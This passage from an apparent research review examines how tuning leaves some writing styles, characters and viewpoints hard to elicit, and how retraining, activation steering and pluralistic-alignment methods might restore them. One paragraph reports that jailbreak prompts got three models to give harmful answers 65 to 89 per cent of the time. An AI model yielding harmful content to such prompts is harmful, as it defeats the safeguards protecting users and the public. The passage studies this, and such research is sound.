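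These descriptions worked without examples or retraining. But the people who wrote them had just looked for flaws in hundreds of texts. An ordinary user may notice that a text sounds artificial without knowing that it needs more place names and less uniform paragraphs, and so may never reach the same style.

Some features also persisted under the new prompts. English peer reviews remained uniform in length and structure, and Chinese student essays kept the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally". The new Arabic tweets expressed everyday feelings more convincingly but were sometimes too cheerful for the subject. Variation in length and structure is hard to get from a single prompt because it is a property of a collection of texts, and each review can follow its instructions while still looking like all the others.

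In a separate comparison, the readers preferred human writing in only about half of the cases, and they tended to choose the model's text when they couldn't tell which was which. If raters do the same when they compare replies for preference tuning, they will reward prose that doesn't sound like ordinary human writing. Wang, Xing and colleagues did not test a base model, so their study cannot show whether tuning caused the original gap.

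### Egoists and villains

Fiction also needs unpleasant people. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of commercial and open models on 800 characters from novels, divided equally between four moral levels. A model received a description of a character and a scene, with the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then listed everything in the performance that didn't fit the character and gave each slip a severity from 1 to 5. The final score was

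score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (worst severity) + 0.15 × (turns of dialogue)

| Moral level | Average score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

The sharpest drop comes with characters who put themselves first, rather than those who set out to do harm. The drop was similar whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character, and having the model reason before answering didn't help. The effect is modest, however. By the formula, the whole difference between paragons and villains equals one extra point of severity for the worst slip in a scene.

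In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk a paranoid king into letting her enter his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened and shoved her. GLM-4.6, which had the highest score for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. The characters in Claude's version are unpleasant, and nothing in it looks like a refusal, but it replaces the cunning with open aggression.

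Yi and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Negative traits did have a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 versus 3.16). But the penalty for loyalty in moral paragons was 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruelty in villains, and no safety rule discourages loyalty. The model rankings are also ambiguous evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 played villains poorly despite being a strong chatbot, as the safety explanation would predict, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse.

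A simpler explanation is that scheming characters are hard to write. Their dialogue has to hide what they want from other characters while still letting the reader see it, and a model without safety training might also struggle with that. The study didn't test any base models, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also didn't give the models any sample dialogue. Someone who included a few pages of the queen's most devious dialogue in the prompt might get a much better scene.

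### Ordinary users

A chatbot's user is another character that tuned models play badly. This matters because developers often have one model play the user to test or train another. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told several tuned models to write like users, with short messages, occasional typos and requests spread over several messages. Pangram, an AI detector, gave real users' messages an average 90 per cent chance of being human, but the average for the prompted models was between 0 and 3 per cent.

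Models prompted to play a user also failed to stay in the role. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer the question itself 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily better at simulating a user. The prompted models rarely ended a conversation when a real user would have.

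The evidence about base models is mixed. Naous and colleagues trained models on real users' messages and got better results starting from a base model than from a tuned one, which suggests that tuning had moved the model away from how users write. Before that training, however, the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted users' messages less accurately than the tuned version. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, was 48, compared with 21 for the tuned version, though the chat format may have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers didn't run base models without this training on the role-playing tests, so they haven't shown that a base model would stay in character any better.

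More detailed prompts help models imitate human users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's simulated users with people in 909 real conversations. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o was too wordy and polite. Its messages became more realistic when the prompt included a profile with more than 25 details, such as how long someone's messages were and how they gave feedback. In maths tutoring, the correlation between assistants' ratings with simulated users and with real ones rose from 0.61 to 0.77. GPT-4o still had trouble making grammatical mistakes and avoiding LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas.

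This seems to conflict with the social media study, in which descriptions of users didn't help. The likely difference is how specific the descriptions were. "Writes messages of 1 to 45 words" gives a model more specific guidance than a summary of someone's interests and manner. Dou and colleagues also took each profile from the conversation they wanted to imitate, so they had more information than most people writing a prompt would.

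Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulated users by how much an assistant improved after training with them. On a benchmark of real requests, an assistant trained with a plain role-playing model beat its untrained version 55 per cent of the time. Starting the conversations with real users' messages and giving the role-player personas raised this to 61 per cent. With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, the figure was 68 per cent. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain. Neither this study nor *SimulatorArena* compared base models with tuned ones as simulated users.

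### The pull back to the assistant

These slips may happen because a tuned model has a home character it tends to return to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *The Assistant Axis* by having three tuned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play up to 275 roles each. They recorded each model's average internal activity in each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. Ghosts, bards and similar figures were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end, but it was nearer the middle along the other main directions.

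The models often kept their own identity when a prompt gave them a profession. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named Alibaba, its developer. After the researchers pushed its internal activity away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. The model could therefore invent a human economist, but the prompt alone did not make it do so. A clearer prompt might have worked, since most people who write "you are an economist" want advice from the model rather than a fictional biography.

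Post-training probably built the assistant from characters that the base model already had. The researchers took this direction from tuned models and used it to push the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant. The base models then described themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. But this experiment does not compare how easily users can get base and tuned models to play other roles.

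The pull toward the assistant persona is also fairly weak. The models moved away from that persona in emotional conversations, in discussions about their own nature, and when users asked for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher or more ironic one. The user's latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so a well-written request can apparently move a model a long way in a single turn.

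Prompts designed to defeat safety training can also make models play harmful characters. When Lu and colleagues used such prompts, the three models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent when asked the same questions directly. This is evidence against blaming all unconvincing villains on a general inability to behave badly. However, the test only required harmful content, which a model can supply without being able to write a subtle liar.

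### Which styles are affected

The table rates the evidence that prompts often fail to bring out each target, and separately records what the studies show about tuning.

| Style, register or character | Evidence that it is hard to elicit | Comparison with base models | Do examples in the prompt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's emails | Weak: tuned models got fairly close | None | Yes, substantially |
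| One person's blog or forum posts | Moderate: the scoring methods disagree | None | A little, and more than a few add almost nothing |
| Casual or hostile replies on social media | Strong for small models | Base models did better but were still easy to detect | Yes, modestly |
| The register of a given text, especially fiction | Moderate: only one main instruction tried | The best base models stayed closer in English | Not tested separately: every prompt included 500 words of the text |
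| Surprising literary prose | Weak: nobody asked for surprise | Tuned models were usually more certain of their wording | Not tested separately: every prompt included the story so far |
| Varied, culturally specific writing | Moderate: better prompts recovered part of it | None | Not tested, but detailed instructions help |
| Egoists and cunning villains | Moderate: a consistent but modest drop | None | Not tested |
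| Ordinary chatbot users | Strong for GPT-4o and small models | Indirect and mixed | Real opening messages and detailed profiles help |
| A professional who isn't an AI | Weak: a clearer prompt might work | Base models share part of the assistant direction, but nobody compared role-playing | Not tested |

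## Getting lost outputs back by retraining or internal steering

Some outputs stay out of reach even when people write good prompts and paste in examples. If a tuned model can't write a convincingly rude tweet on request, it may have lost the ability (the output is erased), or the ability may remain in its weights but prompts no longer bring it out (the output is cut off). A developer might restore a cut-off style with very little training, but would have to teach an erased one again.

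### Telling erased from cut off

More prompting can't settle the question, because a request fails in either case. Researchers can instead change the model itself and check whether the output returns. Training it on a thousand blunt emails would be a poor test, because that might teach bluntness from scratch. Success wouldn't show that the model had kept the ability after preference tuning.

A lost output was probably cut off rather than erased if it returns after a change that supplies no examples of it, or after much less training than a model that never had it would need. If the tuned model relearns the output no faster than a model whose training data never contained it, the output was probably erased. A careful test would give both models the same training and compare their progress. If one repair method fails, that is weak evidence of erasure, since another might work.

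### Recognition tuning

After the one-sided training on cultural values, twelve copies of Llama 3.1 almost never chose the opposing side's answer when told to. Dierking and colleagues then trained these copies a little more, using only questions like those in the recognition test, which ask which of two answers fits a described value. The examples covered both sides, so a model that always picked the side it had been trained to favour would be wrong half the time. None of the examples told the model to take a side.

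| | Before one-sided training | After it | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition test passed | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steering test passed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Written responses to steering, out of 7 | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

A few updates were enough to raise steering above 90 per cent. The models did almost as well on questions about work and family, which neither round of training included. The default mostly remained, but in one copy the trained side's share fell to 35 per cent, so the tuning had reversed much of that copy's earlier training.

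The tuning also damaged some of the copies. Seven of the twelve gave less than a fifth of their probability to the two answer letters, and one wrote usable responses only 21 per cent of the time. The five copies that still gave the letters at least half of their probability also averaged 95 per cent on steering, so the damage doesn't explain the recovery.

A more serious problem, which Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, is that learning may have carried over between two similarly worded tasks. In half of the recognition examples, the correct response was the opposing side's answer, word for word. The training therefore rewarded the models for giving that answer after reading a description of its principle, which is most of what the steering test requires.

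The experiment on political questions strengthens this worry, because recognition tuning raised Llama 3.1's pass rate on the steering test to 66 per cent, from 46 per cent before any one-sided training. The tuning therefore can't only have restored an old ability. A cleaner test would train recognition on one value and measure steering on another.

Even so, a few updates could hardly have taught a model what collectivists would do in hundreds of unfamiliar situations. Most likely, the models retained this knowledge through the one-sided training but no longer used it when an instruction called for it.

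### Fine-tuning on the wanted style

Someone who only wants the style back may not care whether training restores it or teaches it from scratch. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four already tuned models, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets from 2019. They compared tweets the models wrote on controversial topics before and after this training with 11,000 human tweets.

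The table shows some of GPT-4o's results. A score of 0 means no difference from human tweets, and +1 would mean every GPT-4o tweet had more of the feature than every human tweet.

| Feature | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
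| Capital letters relative to lower case | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Fine-tuning brought most features much closer to human writing, but hashtags went from too common to too rare, and the use of capital letters barely changed. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting, because the prompts described a topic or supplied one tweet to rework instead of giving the model a set of samples to imitate. Pagan and colleagues got more mixed results from fine-tuning on social media replies, perhaps because their prompts already included ten replies by the user.

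Training cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours. A small business with a large archive of its own emails could afford that. But fine-tuning makes the new style the default rather than an option available on request, so a model trained on a person's emails to friends might use the same style when writing to a bank.

### Changing a model's internal state

Researchers can also bring out a style without training the model at all. As a model processes a token, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, which make up its internal state. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to that state at every token:

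steered state = ordinary state + strength × steering vector

To make a vector for informality, a researcher typically records the model's internal states on informal and formal texts, averages each group and subtracts the formal average from the informal one. Steering with this vector leaves the weights unchanged. If it produces a fluent informal email, the model must already have been able to write one, since a single fixed vector can't hold much information about English. For example, Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant character, and it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

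*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never put a model into the same internal state as steering does. A model has a limited vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so there are finitely many prompts, and the internal states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves the model away from one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero.

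The proof covers random vectors and ones made by subtracting averages. It also covers a vector chosen to match the state from another prompt. In that case, the two states separate again at the next token with probability one, given that training began from random weights.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one that reproduces the recorded state. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, but it failed at the first token every time with steered states. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt.

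This leaves open whether prompts can produce the same text. A steering vector too weak to change a single word would also put the model into a state that no prompt matches, yet the output would be the same as without steering. Many different states lead to the same next token. If "no" has a probability of 71 per cent in a steered state and 70 per cent in a prompted one, greedy decoding picks it both times, and sampling picks it about equally often.

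Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe their result as one about behaviour, but their data show that behaviour and internal states can diverge. As they added examples to the prompt, up to 64, one model behaved more as it did under steering, while its internal states moved further from the steered ones. They leave open whether prompts can produce states that are merely close to steered ones. For Barry's purposes, that question matters less than whether the emails are good.

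### Preferences that steering serves poorly

Steering works much better for some styles than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences in two tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that brought out the trait most clearly while keeping the text coherent.

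Formal and informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the ten most effective in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, conditional expressions, the third person and the style of a tweet were among the ten least effective in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works well for traits that affect a whole text and resemble how the models usually write. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so applying the same steering at every token is a clumsy way to produce it.

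The vectors came from answers to short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and many became less effective when the models wrote emails or summaries. The vectors for second-person writing and headers weakened considerably in both models, though the one for tweet style improved. Using several vectors at once made each trait weaker and the text less coherent. Barry might get an informal email this way, but one that is also brief and free of sales talk would be harder to get.

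To make each steering vector, Subbiah and colleagues prompted the model to show a trait, kept only the responses that clearly did, and averaged the model's states on them. This method can't make a vector for a style that no prompt produces, because there would be no responses to average. A researcher could record the model's states on human-written texts instead, but vectors from the two sources may not work equally well.

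### Spectrum Tuning

Repairing one lost style at a time is slow, and users want far more styles than a developer could list. Sorensen and colleagues instead train a model to adapt to whatever the prompt contains. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, uses training sequences that each hold many outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers or a collection of poems in the same form.

1. Take a description of the task, followed by the outputs in random order. Where an output needs an input, such as a survey question, place the input before it.
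2. Train the model to predict each output from everything that comes before it.
3. Adjust the weights only for errors on the outputs, and ignore errors on the description and the inputs.
4. In a fifth of the sequences, leave out the description and also ignore errors on the first output, since the model has nothing to base it on.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It can predict later outputs better by inferring what the earlier ones have in common. Ordinary SFT usually shows one good reply per prompt, which provides much less training signal for either skill.

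The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on tasks from data sources outside the training set. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models gave the right answers more probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved less often: it rose in 3 comparisons, fell in 2 and tied in 10. On the World Values Survey questions where ordinary tuning had sharply lowered the typical probability Gemma gave to a person's real answer, Spectrum Tuning raised it from the base model's 22 per cent to about 26.

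Another test used 22 requests with many valid answers that a program could check. The table shows how many different valid answers each version gave in 100 attempts, averaged over the requests and the three model families.

| Version | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
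| Spectrum Tuning from the tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

The models gave more different valid answers when the researchers counted errors on every output. Counting errors only on the first output lowered the number from 42.1 to 33.0 when the models were given examples alone. Counting them only on the last output lowered it from 36.7 to 17.1 when the models were given a description alone.

The bottom row of the table is also moderate evidence that tuning blocked access to the ability to adapt rather than erasing it. Starting from the finished tuned models worked nearly as well as starting from the base models, even though the tests used unfamiliar tasks. If ordinary tuning had permanently destroyed the ability, the tuned models should have done much worse. The evidence is only moderate because the training used 38,800 sequences, enough that the models might have relearned part of the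 skill.

Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good chatbot. Its models use a format of description, input and output instead of a conversation, and they often fail to follow requests such as "in five words". They score about as well as their base models on standard ability tests and generally worse than the ordinary tuned versions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for the best single reply and for steerability, or a way to combine the two when the model is in use.

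### Setting a target for each viewpoint

Stance-distribution matching keeps RLHF but adds a target for how often each viewpoint should appear by default. Dierking and colleagues start from the usual objective and subtract a second penalty:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(p, p₀) − (1/η) × KL(s, q)

Here s gives the share of the model's replies that take each stance, and q gives the shares the developer wants. A smaller η keeps s closer to q.

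Two theorems describe the best solution when each reply takes exactly one stance. According to Theorem 1, the new penalty changes only how often each stance appears. If ordinary RLHF would make one essay against an airport twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely, so the model still benefits from what the reward says about good writing. Theorem 2 gives the new shares:

share of a stance ∝ (its share under RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

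In the earlier airport example, 30 per cent of the starting model's replies opposed the airport, and a one-point reward penalty cut that to 0.3 per cent when β was 5. With an even target and an η of 1, α is 5/6 and the opposing share is about 27 per cent. That share barely changes when β is 1,000, a setting at which ordinary RLHF would almost eliminate the stance. The developer still has to choose η carefully, because with the same β and an η of 10 the share would be only 0.005 per cent.

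Dierking and colleagues trained a looser version. One language model picks out the questions on which a value matters and rates the stance of each sampled reply from 1 to 7. Replies get extra reward if their stance has recently been too rare and lose reward if it has been too common. The program counts stances across all relevant questions, not for each question. The trained model could therefore meet an even target while always favouring the airport and always opposing a new motorway.

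In a preliminary test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to favour one side of one value while matching a target on another value. Over two runs, the default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 per cent and from 82 to 91 per cent. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, so the model moved closer to the target but didn't reach it.

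They didn't test whether these models could take a requested side, and they state that their theorems don't guarantee it. Applying the penalty too widely could make steering worse. If someone asks for the case against an airport, a 50/50 target would push the model towards ignoring the request half the time, so developers would need to apply the penalty only to prompts that don't name a side.

### Annotations that preserve variety

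Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed the base model's training as well. They had a language model tag passages in the training data with details such as topic, location and the people involved, then trained the new model to write the tags before each passage. During SFT, the model saw a prompt, the tags for the reply and then the reply, but the loss excluded the tags. The model could therefore learn from the replies how to answer well while keeping the broader range of subjects it had learned before SFT.

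When asked for a story, the finished model first writes tags and then a story to match them. One sample began with tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, while a model with ordinary SFT wrote about a young girl named Alice. The researchers measured variety as the average entropy over eight features of the stories, such as location and genre. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, average entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after SFT and 8.30 with annotations, so the method recovered about 85 per cent of the entropy lost in SFT. Average scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests were almost identical, at 62.3 and 62.4 per cent.

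Getting the full benefit requires annotated base training, so existing models would need new base training. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to the 6.64 from ordinary SFT than to the 7.67 from the full method.

The study tested SFT rather than preference tuning, and it measured variety rather than whether users could get a particular story. The tags might help users do that too, since a product could let them write their own, but the researchers didn't test this. The tags described content rather than wording, so preserving a plain or clumsy register would probably require tags for style.

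### Copying the variety of the training data

Ordinary SFT doesn't always need such protection. In another experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the models' own stories were more varied when the training stories were. If SFT reproduces the variety of its examples, it should also be able to correct a model that is too varied.

Experiments on surveys and programming problems, published by Skobelev and colleagues in September 2026, confirm that retraining can bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of people's. Their collision ratio is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. On the surveys, roughly 3,000 training examples brought every model's median ratio within 10 per cent of 1. Programs almost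 never match exactly, so the researchers compared the structure of the code instead. Training moved the median ratios for programs, which had ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, closer to 1.

Training on too little data can move a model further from the human level. On one survey, the model that began closest to that level rose to a ratio of 2.22 early in training before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues explain such swings by splitting the average error into parts. Random variation between training runs tends to make answers match more often. Consistent error tends to do the same, but it can make answers match less often if it takes probability away from the most common human answers.

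They also prove that the chance of two model answers matching differs from the chance of two people's answers matching by at most the square root of KL(people, model). If that divergence is 0.01 and people's answers match 40 per cent of the time, the model's must match between 30 and 50 per cent of the time. But equal chances of matching don't imply a small divergence. If 70 per cent of people say yes and a model says yes 30 per cent of the time, both have the same chance of a match, although the model's majority answer is the opposite of people's. A collision ratio of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model gives minority views their proper share, or that a user can get a minority view by asking.

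### Costs and access

| Method | What the researchers needed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition tuning | Examples labelled for both sides and a small number of updates | Developers and customers with fine-tuning access |
| Fine-tuning on human tweets | 800 or 2,000 tweets and up to $26 | Developers and customers with fine-tuning access |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | About 3,000 answers for a good match | Developers and customers with fine-tuning access |
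| Activation steering | Sample texts and separate adjustments for each style | Anyone who can run the weights |
| Spectrum Tuning | 38,800 sequences from over 40 data sources | Developers and anyone who can train open weights |
| Stance-distribution matching | A reward model, a judge and about 74,000 sampled replies per run | Mainly developers |
| Annotation-based training | A new base model and tags for its training data | Developers of base models |

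Customers can retrain or steer a closed model only if the company offers a way to do it. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's website, without access to its weights, but a company can withdraw or restrict such a service. Steering requires access to the model's internal state, so the company would have to build a control for it.

Someone who uses only a chat app can't apply any of these methods to the company's model. They can try better prompts, including verbalized sampling, or switch to an open model and learn to fine-tune it. The Llama models in the tweet experiment ran in Google Colab, a service that rents computers through a web browser, so a determined hobbyist could do this. Barry writes software and could probably do it too, but it is a lot of work for one email to a magazine.

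## What unreachable outputs mean for pluralistic alignment

Barry could have written his own email, but the stakes are higher when people who disagree about politics, religion or how to raise children all rely on one model that serves some of them much better than others. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and views differ. Whether unreachable outputs defeat that aim depends on what "serve" means.

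### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question by presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
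- A steerably pluralistic model gives replies that faithfully reflect whatever perspective the prompt specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 per cent of a town opposes a new airport, so do 30 per cent of the replies.

These forms of pluralism require different outputs to be reachable. Overton pluralism requires only one kind, a survey of the reasonable views, which the model must give when someone asks the plain question. Steerable pluralism requires the model to reply faithfully from every permitted perspective when a prompt names or shows that perspective.

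Under distributional pluralism, a user can reach every view in the population by repeating the plain question, but a rare view can take many repetitions. If one person in a thousand holds a view, a user needs about 3,000 replies to be fairly sure of seeing it. A model that matches the population perfectly can therefore leave a small minority's view practically unreachable, unless it also responds to requests for that view.

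Suppose 60 per cent of a town wants the airport, 30 per cent opposes it, and 10 per cent would accept it with a ban on night flights. Each model below satisfies one form of pluralism and fails the other two.

| How the model behaves | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always surveys all three views, even when asked for a speech | Yes | No | No |
| Favours the airport by default, but argues any view faithfully on request | No | Yes | No |
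| Takes one position per reply, in the town's proportions, whatever the prompt asks for | No | No | Yes |

A resident who has to speak against the airport at a public meeting needs the steerable model. A newcomer who wants to understand the dispute would do better with the survey, and a pollster testing a questionnaire might want the town's proportions.

Real models show a similar split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to contested questions, argued for either side as debaters, and took definite stances as judges. For instance, they relied on constitutional precedent when judging whether children born in the US to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. The paper likens the three roles to the three forms of pluralism, with judging as the distributional one. Likening judging to distributional pluralism seems wrong to the extent that a judge keeps taking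 the same stance, because the public is divided on these questions.

### How many views one answer covers

Lake and colleagues argued that tuning moves models from distributional towards Overton pluralism. If so, a tuned model's answer to a contested question should cover most of the reasonable views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this is true of eight tuned models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

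The 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 contested questions, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well each model's reply represented their own view. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. A reply counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

A model's score is the average share of viewpoints its replies cover. A weighted version gives more weight to viewpoints that more people hold. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants supported stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position. A reply that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score would be 0.66.

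| | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Imaginary reply that covers one viewpoint (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All eight models' replies combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group. The low scores probably reflect the test as much as the models. People with the same view can disagree about whether a reply represents it, and someone whose view gets one paragraph out of six may not feel "mostly represented".

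The models also answered only the plain question, so the scores measure their default behaviour. A participant who felt left out might have got a good statement of their view by asking for it. The study included no base models, so it cannot show what tuning did. However, 45 of the questions came from PRISM, the collection on which Olmo 3's answers became much more alike after post-training.

A reply can be neutral without being pluralistic, because a bland centrist answer can seem fair to both main parties while leaving out most of what people think. Among seven models, those that other raters had found more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so the distinction rests more on the reasoning than on the data.

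Developers can't survey 1,208 people for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for 15 political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven scores in each ranking still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, largely because Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first instead of seventh. For now, developers should be wary of using predicted ratings to choose between models.

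### An argument that tuning fails some users

Most users can get a default answer without effort. The worry about unreachable outputs concerns people who ask for something else, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. People reasonably disagree about what makes a good answer.
2. One model serves many of these people.
3. Serving them requires that they can reach their own views and ways of speaking with prompts they would plausibly write.
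4. Tuning puts some of those views and ways of speaking out of reach.
5. So tuning a model on a single signal fails some of its users.

There is good evidence that people disagree about which replies are better. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests. Raters often split, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over the options. Careless rating could explain part of this, but it wouldn't explain why people who voted alike on gun control formed recognisable groups.

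The other steps are more open to challenge.

### Some outputs should stay out of reach

A chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb, even though some people would like to know. Serving people therefore can't require letting them reach every output they want, and someone has to decide which outputs to exclude.

Sorensen and colleagues accept this for all three forms. Their definition of a reasonable answer allows for safety restrictions, and they recognise that any choice of permitted perspectives may be subjective or arbitrary. A survey of views can also create false balance by giving a weak claim the same space as a strong one, so they suggest stating how much support each view has. A model that matches a population exactly would also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

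The choice also depends on whose opinions count. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether they are measuring success against a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Suppose a developer treats a view as reasonable if a tenth of people hold it. The view that an airport should close might then count as reasonable in the villages under its flight path but not in the country as a whole. Stance-distribution matching has the same problem because it needs a target share for each view before training can begin.

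This objection limits the argument to legitimate views but doesn't refute it. A company that excludes bomb-making instructions can publish the rule, and critics can dispute it. But no company has a rule against plain emails, so if they become unreachable because raters happened to like polite ones, nobody chose that outcome. Researchers could separate the two cases by comparing unreachable outputs with the developer's published rules.

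### Switching to another model

Users who can't get what they want from one model can try another, but that helps only if the models have different gaps. Jiang and colleagues offer some reason to doubt that the gaps differ. They gave 100 open-ended requests to each of more than 70 models, 50 times per request, and scored how similar pairs of replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they report in most detail, the average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

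Some replies even shared wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues call this convergence the Artificial Hivemind.

Two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whatever ideas they contain, so the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of replies to unrelated requests is a poor baseline for those scores. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses Jiang and colleagues' data to make a fairer comparison, pairing replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between two models.

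Some of the effect remained, as pairs of replies to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. But neither study has a human baseline, and people might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that most of them had submitted AI-written text.

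In the researchers' own test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent of replies compared time to a river. Across twelve topics, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent when the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. That figure excludes replies the researchers couldn't classify, which became more common, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* no longer treats replies to unrelated requests as a matched comparison, and it presents training as one part of a wider solution.

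None of this shows that models share the same unreachable outputs, since all of these models would very probably compare time to a thief if asked. Testing whether switching models helps requires specific requests. In one earlier comparison, Grok-4 and Gemma 3 took on values that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, so switching can help. Combining eight models also raised the coverage of viewpoints to 0.69, while no single model scored above 0.41.

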